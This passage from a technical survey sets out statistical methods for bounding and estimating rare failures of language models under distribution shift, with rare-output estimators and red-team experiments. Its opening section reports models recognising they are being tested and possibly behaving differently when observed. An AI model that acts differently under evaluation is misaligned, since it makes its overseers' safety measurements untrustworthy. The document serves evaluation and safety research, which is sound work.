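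The direction of the effect is uncertain too. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack simulated outside systems while often considering that they might be fake, and couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

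Realistic prompts reduce test awareness but don't eliminate it. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in its reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's lead, though unexpressed awareness still could.

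A more direct check compares the model's behaviour in replayed and real conversations instead of asking about its beliefs. When GPT-5.4 replays its own real conversations, any difference between the failure rates in the two settings includes the effect of recognising the replay, even if the model doesn't mention it. OpenAI made this comparison for internal coding tasks and found similar rates of misbehaviour in both settings. The check is possible only once a model is in use, and only for failures common enough to measure.

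## Carrying a bound from test prompts to different prompts in use

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends an overdose whenever someone asks about liquid medicine for a small child, and never otherwise. Only one question in 10,000 is of this kind in the log that supplies the test prompts. A sample of 300 will probably include none of them, and the tester will report the usual upper bound of just under 1%, which is correct for the log. If the pharmacy later puts the chatbot on its web page for new parents, where nine questions in ten are of this kind, the failure rate there will be 90%.

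Kaur shows that, however large a test is, there could be a set of prompts that is rare enough for the test to miss but makes up nearly all the traffic in use. A clean result therefore does not by itself limit the failure rate in deployment. A real model's failure rate can differ greatly between kinds of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that the probability of a model leaking a password stayed below 0.7% under the mildest of several kinds of attack. Under GCG, an algorithm that searches for strings of tokens that break a model's defences, it was above 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords.

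To draw conclusions about behaviour in use, the tester must assume some link between the distribution of test prompts and the distribution of prompts in use. The usual starting point is covariate shift, where the mix of prompts changes but each prompt keeps the same elicitation probability. Covariate shift alone doesn't rule out the liquid-medicine disaster, so the tester must also assume a limit on how much the mix changes.

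### A cap on the density ratio

The density ratio $w(x) = D_{\text{use}}(x)/D_{\text{test}}(x)$ is the number of times more common a prompt is in use than in the test. If every prompt in use can also occur in the test, the deployment failure rate is

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_x D_{\text{use}}(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x w(x)\,D_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(x)$$

Suppose the ratio of a prompt's probability in use to its probability in the test never exceeds $W$. Then the failure rates in use and in the test satisfy $F_{\text{use}} \le W F_{\text{test}}$. A test with 0 failures in 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.1% on $F_{\text{test}}$ at 95% confidence, so with $W = 20$ the bound on $F_{\text{use}}$ is 2.0%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 5,990 prompts with no failures, compared with 299 if prompts in use had the same distribution as the test prompts. For prompts about liquid medicine, the ratio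 is 9,000, so the 3,000-prompt test gives a bound of 900%, which is useless.

The cap of 20 is hard to justify from data, because most prompts of more than a few words occur only once in any log, so nobody can estimate their ratios by counting. A tester can guarantee the cap by drawing each test prompt from current use with 5% probability and from anywhere else otherwise. No prompt can then be more than 20 times as common in use as in the test. But only about 150 of the 3,000 test prompts would then come from current use, and those 150, if clean, give an upper bound of 2.0% on their own. The other 2,850 might reveal useful failures, but they barely lower the bound.

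### Adding the distance between the distributions

If some prompts in use could never occur in the test, their density ratio is infinite. Total variation distance still works in that case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the distance is $d$, then

$$F_{\text{use}} \le F_{\text{test}} + d$$

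With a distance of 0.3, the 3,000 clean prompts give an upper bound of 30.1% on the failure rate, made up of 0.1% from the test and 30% because all of the traffic that moved might fail. More testing can shrink only the 0.1%. A bound of 1% from the same test would require a distance of 0.009 or less.

Such a small distance is very hard to demonstrate. Two samples of long prompts usually have no text in common, so the measured distance between them is the maximum possible even if they come from the same log. Sorting prompts into topics gives a measurable distance, but it ignores differences within a topic and so can only be too low. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) replace total variation with the distance between numerical summaries of the prompts, multiplied by an unknown constant. They call the result "a statement about how a penalty scales and not a certificate".

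### Separate bounds for separate kinds of traffic

A tester who knows which kinds of prompt are becoming more common can get a much tighter bound. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's traffic is ordinary questions, 4% is questions on sensitive subjects and 1% is attempts to trick it. The tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from each kind and sees 0, 5 and 100 failures. With a Bonferroni correction, the upper bounds on the three failure rates hold together with 95% confidence. Multiplying each bound by that kind's share of traffic and adding the results gives an upper bound on the overall failure rate.

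| Kind of prompt | Failures in 1,000 | Upper bound | Contribution at 95%, 4%, 1% | Contribution at 91%, 4%, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.41% | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| Sensitive | 5 | 1.23% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Tricks | 100 | 12.2% | 0.12% | 0.61% |
| All traffic | | | 0.56% | 1.03% |

If trick prompts grow from 1% to 5% of traffic, the bound nearly doubles and the best estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.52%, though the model is the same. The tester doesn't need a new test, because the three bounds hold whatever the traffic shares are. Pooling the results would give 105 failures in 3,000, or 3.5%, which estimates the failure rate only for a service whose traffic is split equally among the three types of prompt.

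Most of the original 0.56% comes from ordinary prompts, which had no failures, so testing more of them would help most. With 3,000 ordinary prompts and still no failures, the total would fall to 0.30%. An untested fourth kind that makes up 0.5% of traffic would add about half a percentage point, because the tester has to allow for all of it failing.

The method assumes that the test prompts of each kind are a random sample of the prompts of that kind in use. If the tricks get cleverer, the 12.2% no longer applies, even if they still make up 1% of prompts.

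### Weighting each test prompt

Importance weighting extends the idea to differences between individual prompts. Each result counts in proportion to the prompt's density ratio:

$$\hat F_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,g(x_i,y_i)$$

If the weights are right, the weighted estimate is correct on average, but a few large weights can dominate it. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, $\left(\sum w_i\right)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test prompts are of a kind that is 50 times as common in use as in the test, and so makes up half of the traffic. The effective sample size is then about 119, and the tester has only 30 prompts to represent that half of the traffic.

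The formula can be misleading because it uses only the weights, not where the failures are. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that may decline to answer. In one family of simulations, the effective sample size had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of labelled examples needed for a certificate. A similar quantity, covering only the questions the system answered, had a correlation of 0.94.

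After a test with no failures, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are. To get a bound, the tester can keep each test prompt with probability $w(x)/W$. The kept prompts are a random sample from the deployment distribution, so the ordinary formula applies to them. About $n/W$ prompts remain, which is again 150 for 3,000 prompts and a cap of $W = 20$.

In practice nobody knows the weights, so the standard approach is to estimate them by training a classifier to tell test prompts from prompts in use. If the classifier gives a prompt the probability $q$ of coming from use, the estimated weight is proportional to $q/(1-q)$. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tried this on measurements of aircraft wings with five variables. One kind of classifier was completely certain in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so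 they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. That caps $q/(1-q)$ at 99, a limit that isn't based on how common a prompt is in use. Text gives a classifier many more clues than five measurements do, so this problem should be worse for prompts.

Missing support is worse because the calculation can still look correct. If parents ask about liquid medicine and the test contains no such question, there is no result to weight. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the estimate describes only the part of the traffic that the test covers.

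A classifier can also miss a difference that matters. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out that estimated weights are based on a numerical summary that loses some of the text's information, and that they leave out facts that were never in the text, such as who wrote it. If users ask about larger doses than the test prompts do, and the summary barely reflects dose size, the weighted estimate will be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on this error, but the limit depends on how strongly the missing information affects both the traffic and the failures. The tester has to assume those values, though comparisons with observed variables can suggest a plausible range.

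They also describe a doubly robust estimator, which adds a model $m(x)$ that predicts the failure probability of each prompt. It averages the predictions over $N$ prompts from use, then corrects them with the weighted errors from the test:

$$\hat F_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,[g(x_i,y_i)-m(x_i)]$$

The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. This helps when the test found some failures. If it found none, a model trained on the results will predict a zero chance of failure for every prompt, and the estimate will again be zero.

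Having to estimate the weights can greatly reduce how often a system can be certified. Liu and colleagues wanted to certify both that a system answers at least a given share of questions and that at most a given share of its answers are wrong. Their method issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the true weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version issued a false certificate, whereas a simpler method that treated the estimates as exact broke its limits by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method issued no certificates.

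### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that the next response's score will probably not exceed, rather than estimating a failure rate. Suppose a tester has toxicity scores for 99 responses, and the next prompt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The new response's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is at most a 5% chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 old scores. This works for any model and any score. The prompts don't have to be independent, only exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable.

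Risk control uses similar reasoning to choose a setting, such as the score at which a chatbot hands over to a person, so that the average loss stays below a target. Some versions guarantee this with 95% confidence for the data in hand, while others guarantee it only on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which gives the second kind of guarantee, warns that the risk can exceed the target for a particular calibration set.

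For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight the old scores by their density ratios. In the ranking for a new prompt $x$, old score $i$ gets the share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the new prompt's own share goes to a score of infinity, because nobody has seen its score yet. If the 99 old prompts have a weight of 1 each and the new one has a weight of 20, its share is 20/119, or 17%. That is more than 5%, so the threshold is infinite. With correct weights, a prompt very unlike the old ones therefore gets an empty guarantee and not a false one.

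In the experiment on wings, the target was for 90% of intervals to contain the true value. After a shift, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 82.2%, while the weighted version achieved 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. These results are encouraging, but the shift was artificial and in two of five variables, and one of the classifiers used to estimate the weights used the correct formula for the shift.

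Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to a chatbot in *Prompt Risk Control*. They had toxicity scores for 40,000 responses to fairly ordinary queries, but none for responses to their 38,961 red-team prompts. They estimated the weights with a classifier, kept a random subset as described above, and widened the bound to allow for errors in the weights. The median toxicity on the red-team prompts was 0.00083. A bound from the ordinary queries alone, 0.00078, was slightly too low, while the corrected bound, 0.01541, was high enough.

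The corrected bound is nearly 19 times the true value, and the uncorrected one missed by only 6%, so this single comparison is a weak test of the method. The choice of the median matters more, because the median can be close to zero even when 49% of responses are extremely toxic. A bound on the share of responses above some toxicity score would be more useful for safety.

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li certify a system that checks a response while the model is writing it. A guardrail model, which is a classifier for unsafe text, scores each statement, and the system goes back and rewrites any that score badly. Every configuration they tested stayed below the permitted average risk of 0.10 on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with attack strings added. But the risk is the probability the guardrail assigns to the response being unsafe, so harmful text that the guardrail misses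 counts as safe. The bound also applies only to prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts, and the paper does not correct for the shift to requests from real users, which are not exchangeable with them.

Opoku and Banahene examined methods that adjust the threshold after every response. If the last score was above the threshold, the method sets the next one to allow fewer such scores, and otherwise to allow more. They prove that the share of scores above the threshold ends up near the target for any sequence of prompts and any weighting of past prompts. In experiments that included toxicity scores, weighting past prompts by similarity to the current one brought no consistent benefit.

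A guarantee for any sequence holds under shift, but it covers only the share of scores above a moving threshold, not how toxic the responses are. If a model becomes more toxic, the threshold rises until the target share of scores is above it again. The guarantee therefore protects users only if a high threshold triggers an action, such as a human review. The method also needs a score for each response soon after the model gives it.

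### Averages, groups and single prompts

All of these guarantees can hold while one group of users gets much worse results than the rest. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer, so that at most 10% of its answers would be wrong. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

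Their alternative also sets thresholds for individual groups, using Clopper-Pearson bounds and a Bonferroni correction. On science questions with an unchanged mix, two of three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. With these thresholds, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions instead of 85%. The method also requires someone to identify the groups and have enough examples of each. A group with 20 clean results has an upper bound of 14% even before correction.

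A guarantee for each prompt is impossible without more assumptions or more data. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method giving such a guarantee for every continuous distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. A tester can bound the elicitation probability of one prompt by sampling it repeatedly, as Nazeri and colleagues do, but that bound doesn't cover similar prompts. Kang and colleagues word their main theorem as if it limited the risk of each response, but their proof bounds the mean risk. With a mean risk of 0.10, one prompt in ten could produce a harmful response every time.

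### Changes that weights cannot repair

Weighting the test results can correct for a changed mix of prompts, but not for changes in what happens after a prompt arrives. If the pharmacy lets its chatbot place orders, the question "Can I get more of these?" can lead to a failure that was impossible during the test, so no weighting of the old results can account for it. The largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation came from differences like this in the conditions, not from differences in the prompts.

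Changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede each user's message, has a similar effect. Salem and colleagues report that they can restore their guarantees after a shift in prompts by resetting the thresholds with new labelled examples. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how an automated judge can become unreliable even when the prompts stay the same. A changed system may write in a style or at a length that the judge scores more highly, so the same score no longer indicates the same quality. The paper's remedy is to compare the judge's scores with more reliable labels for each new system, and to recalibrate the judge or withhold the result if they disagree.

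A new language is a case of missing support. If the test was in English and a third of users now write in Polish, the total variation distance is at least a third and the density ratio is unbounded. The tester could assume that the model fails equally often in both languages, but that is what the bound was supposed to establish. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues offer a less arbitrary way to connect tested tasks to unseen ones. They found that the scores of 157 models on 86 tasks largely reflect about eight underlying abilities, which lets them predict a model's score on an unseen task, with an interval. This is useful for average performance on tasks that draw on the same abilities, but it isn't designed for a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts.

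Users also react to the model, for instance by sharing jailbreaks that work. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, where it depends on earlier data. Weighting the test data can handle feedback if we know the formula for how new inputs depend on old results, but nobody has such a formula for the users of a chatbot. A jailbreak that makes up one prompt in 100,000 today could make up one in 100 next week, which is a density ratio of 1,000. An attacker looking for the worst prompt can send only that prompt after finding it.

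For many of these changes, testing again takes less work than correcting the old test's result. If the pharmacy draws 299 new prompts from the changed service and finds no failures, it gets an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate without a linking assumption. That bound holds as long as the service and its traffic stay the same.

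## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends an overdose once in a million prompts. By the rule of three, a tester must draw about three million prompts at random without seeing this failure to show that the rate is no higher than that. Measuring the rate requires more responses, about $p/\varepsilon^2$ to estimate a failure rate $p$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$. For a rate of one in a million and a standard error a tenth of that size, the tester needs about 100 million.

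Several methods try to estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer test prompts. Some use information that a pass-or-fail count ignores, such as the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Others sample more heavily where failures are likely, then correct for having done so. Each method produces either an estimate of the failure rate, which may be too high or too low, or a bound on it.

| Method | What is random | Result | What the tester needs |
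|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts | Prompts and responses | Estimate | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt |
| Sampling from a less safe copy of the model | Responses to one prompt | Estimate | The model's weights |
| Learning which prompts cause failures | Prompts and responses | Estimate | Responses, and a template for the prompts |
| Approaching a failure in steps | Prompts | Estimate | Responses, and a score for how bad each one is |
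| Adding up the probabilities of responses | Responses to one prompt | Bound | Token probabilities |
| Predicting the first unsafe response | Prompts and responses | Bound | Many responses to some of the prompts |

### Rare outputs of very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work on language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how to estimate how often a model's output has some property when prompts come from a fully specified distribution and the property is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In their tests, the property was that a particular token was the model's top choice, and the models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The prompts were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently from lists such as English words or Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to establish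 the true rates, then tested how well different methods could recover rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only 65,536 model calls.

One group of methods searched for prompts that produce the token. A second approach instead split the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every example of one part with every example of the other, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial activations that would produce the token.

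Searching worked better on average, but Wu and Hilton point out a case where it must fail. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, which is a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$ because the outputs behave as if they were random. Searching is similarly hard when a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password.

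Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens the searches often discover nothing and return zero. The activation method tends to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. The original comparison hid the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. A tester wouldn't know those rates. The choice of method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. When the two errors counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's new method did better than the activation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

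### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Two models might both pass 1,000 prompts, but if one has a few prompts on which it fails once in 100 attempts, it's much more likely to fail in use. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
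2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out probabilities close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, the fitted line and the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts are

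$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

where $a$ is negative. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples tend towards one of three shapes, whatever distribution they came from. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%. The forecast is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts and 6.5% for a million.

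The main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, starting at 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of 250 on average. It also made the more dangerous error, forecasting too low, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

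To save money, the team calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions in these experiments, which is much lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. At 100 responses per prompt, a forecast from 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 responses, and most prompts with elicitation probabilities well below 1% still get an estimate of zero.

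The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even then, the test has to contain some of the dangerous prompts. For example, 1,000 prompts from the pharmacy's log have a 90% chance of including none of the rare questions about liquid medicine for small children. If none are included, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary questions, and a line through them contains no information about the liquid medicine. The experiments also extrapolated over at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would take six.

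### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

A prompt that gets a safe response once may get a harmful one if it is sent many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

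Sampling 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe copy of the model instead. They average the model's activations over unsafe and safe examples, take the difference, and add it to the activations while the model is writing, which makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each harmful response by how much rarer it is in the original. If $Q$ is the copy's distribution over responses and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are responses drawn from it, the estimate is

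$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\Pr(y_k \mid x)}{Q(y_k \mid x)}\,g(x,y_k)$$

This is importance weighting, as for a mismatch between test and deployment prompts, but here the tester created the mismatch and can calculate the weights exactly. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful responses:

| Response | Probability in the model | Probability in the copy | Weight |
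|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 |
| Harmful B | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 |

In 1,000 responses from the copy, A will come up about 300 times and B about 200 times. The estimate is $(300 \times 0.0003 + 200 \times 0.00005)/1000 = 0.0001$, or 0.01%, which is correct. A thousand responses from the original model would contain no failure 90% of the time.

If there is also a harmful response C, with a probability of 0.04% in the model but only 0.001% in the copy, the true elicitation probability rises to 0.05%. In 99% of tests, 1,000 responses from the copy will not include C, and the estimate will still be about 0.01%. In the other 1%, C will appear with a weight of 40 and the estimate will jump to about 4%. The method is correct on average, but the usual estimate is a fifth of the true value. The standard error does not reveal this, because repeated tests nearly always agree.

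Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by blending the original model's token probabilities into the copy's and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. But with an equal blend, each token can still double the weight, so a weight can reach $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ after ten blended tokens.

In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The accuracy check was rough at that level because the reference values were themselves estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. One harmful response among 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.00025% to 0.056% for the true probability. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful response in the 10,000, so it couldn't test the much smaller estimates that the method sometimes gives.

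One of those concerned a request to Phi-4 for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated probability of failure was five in a trillion. When another model reworded the request in 25 ways, the estimate for the worst version was 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Even a perfect estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

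### Learning which prompts cause failures

Each prompt in the pharmacists' specification combines one of 400 medicines, one of 10 kinds of patient and one of 25 wordings. Suppose the chatbot recommends an overdose for just one medicine and two kinds of patient, a failure rate of 0.05%. A batch of 10,000 random prompts will contain about five failures, all naming the same medicine. It would be wasteful to ignore this pattern when drawing the next batch.

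The cross-entropy method automates this. After each batch of prompts, a program raises the probability of the medicines, patients and wordings that appeared in the failures, repeating this for several rounds. It then estimates the failure rate from prompts drawn from the new distribution, weighting each prompt to correct for its changed probability. After ten rounds with the settings in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), about 65% of the prompts would name the dangerous medicine, and over 40% of all prompts would cause a failure.

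Kim and colleagues applied the method to nine school maths problems, varying the names and numbers to give about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority vote over several responses was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

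The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem. Most of the others were between 1 and 17, and there was almost no saving where failures were common and spread out. The standard errors were mostly around 1% of the estimate. These figures somewhat overstate the savings, because they compare ordinary sampling with the batch sizes that turned out best, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

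If the program always draws 10% of the prompts from the original distribution, for example, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure can't have the huge weight that response C had. But if the program has concentrated on one medicine and a new batch of $n$ prompts has no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about $30/n$, ten times the bound from $n$ ordinary prompts.

A more serious problem is that the program can adjust its distribution only when it finds failures. At one failure per million, even the paper's largest batch, 100,000 prompts, would contain none 90% of the time, leaving the distribution unchanged. "Five nines" means a failure rate of 0.001%, but most of the rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were at least ten times higher. Where a million prompts produced no failures, they could only report the ordinary bound.

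### Approaching a failure in steps

Scoring how bad each response is lets the search for failures begin before any have occurred. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with RareTrap, which uses subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering, to estimate how often a model runs on for 20,000 tokens or gets stuck repeating itself.

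To measure runaway length, RareTrap sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the response remains above the length that the top 100 reached. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, all above the threshold, and the program again keeps the top 100. The failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens, and the estimate was

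$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

The procedure took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one failure. The advantage grows as failures get rarer. With six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the product is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and the procedure takes 5,500 prompts. If the draws within each step were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. In practice it would be larger, because each new prompt is a variation on an earlier one.

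Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 to 3,700 prompts for each estimate. In the four cases they compared with ordinary sampling, the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim accuracy for failures much rarer than those in the comparison, so the advantage shown in the six-step calculation remains theoretical.

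A program built each 40-token prompt from random numbers and a second model's vocabulary, so the prompts were mostly nonsense. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. RareTrap therefore gives the failure rate for one artificial distribution, as do the experiments on maths problems and on tiny models. Applying that rate to real users requires the same assumptions about density ratios as any other test does.

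Each step must also bring the search closer to the failure. A response of 8,000 tokens is plausibly a step towards one of 20,000, but a polite refusal isn't a step towards instructions for a bomb. If a password turns a normal answer directly into a dangerous one, prompts close to the password have ordinary scores, so the program is no more likely to keep them than other ordinary prompts. The product can then look precise while leaving out the worst failures.

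### Adding up the probabilities of responses

For a single prompt, a tester with access to token probabilities can avoid sampling error. The possible responses form a tree that branches at each token. If a model starts with "Sure" 0.2% of the time and continues with forbidden instructions in 30% of those cases, this path adds 0.06 percentage points to the elicitation probability. The total over any set of harmful paths is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, and it holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

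Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful paths, prioritising likely ones whose activations resemble those of harmful responses. This gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. A poor search lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked for bomb ingredients, 1,000 tokens of computation gave a lower bound of about four in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. Both bounds are correct, although they differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

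The lower bound proves that the model can produce a response the grader rejects, but even a very small lower bound can't show that the model is safe. The grader in this experiment was a list of three chemical names, so a warning that mentioned one of them would also have counted as harmful.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both lower and upper bounds on the elicitation probability. The program, which *Lumos* used to bound email leaks, starts with bounds of 0% and 100%. At each step it takes the most likely unfinished response and calculates the probability of every possible next token. The grader checks each response once it is complete. If harmful responses account for 5% of the probability so far, safe ones for 55% and unfinished ones for 40%, the elicitation probability must be between 5% and 45%. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always taking the most likely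 unfinished response is the fastest way to resolve every response above a given probability.

The BEAVER paper tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and called a prompt risky if its elicitation probability was above 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. But the sampling method also had to prove its results with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the different responses it drew. A tester who accepts 95% confidence needs only four harmful responses out of ten to put a prompt above 10%. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose average elicitation probability was at least 76%, ten responses would nearly always be enough, and generating them would take at most 320 model calls, compared with BEAVER's average of 511.

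BEAVER has difficulty bounding rare failures because it leaves part of the tree of possible responses unexplored. On toxicity, it left between a fifth and two fifths of the probability unresolved on average, even though responses had at most 32 tokens. To show that a prompt fails at most once in a million attempts, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. Long responses make this much harder, because the number of paths grows with every token.

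BEAVER can also support a claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a specification that put adversarial instructions before requests to complete computer code. They ran BEAVER on each prompt, counting insecure code as a failure, and recorded how many prompts were risky. For every model, at least 27% of the prompts in that distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. The confidence level reflects only the random sampling of prompts, because the verdict on each prompt is certain.

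### Predicting the first unsafe response

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a user can request for one prompt before an unsafe one appears. If responses are independent and the elicitation probability is $p$, the chance that the first unsafe response is number $L$ or later is $(1-p)^{L-1}$. A 90% chance that the first 999 responses are all safe therefore corresponds to an elicitation probability of about one in 9,500. A higher number means a safer prompt, so a lower bound is reassuring.

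The method trains a model to predict this number from the text of the prompt, then corrects the predictions using other prompts for which the tester samples responses up to some limit. Many of those prompts reach the limit without an unsafe response, just as some patients are still alive when a medical study ends. The tester sets the limits by a known random rule before sampling, so the correction can give more weight to prompts that got enough responses to make up for those that did not. Afterwards, the method can make a prediction for a new prompt without sampling any responses.

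The guarantee is that, for at least a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, the first unsafe response will not come before the predicted number of responses. It holds even if responses to the same prompt influence each other, as when a user asks for another try, but the prompts themselves must be independent draws from one distribution. With 10,000 calibration prompts and weights of up to 10, allowing for a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration sample lowers the formally guaranteed share from 90% to 65%. Sampling every prompt deeply enough to keep the weights at 1 would raise it to about 85%, but would require many more responses.

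Even the full 90% guarantee is an average over prompts, like other conformal guarantees, so it would still hold if the chatbot recommended an overdose in its first answer to one customer in ten.

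## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

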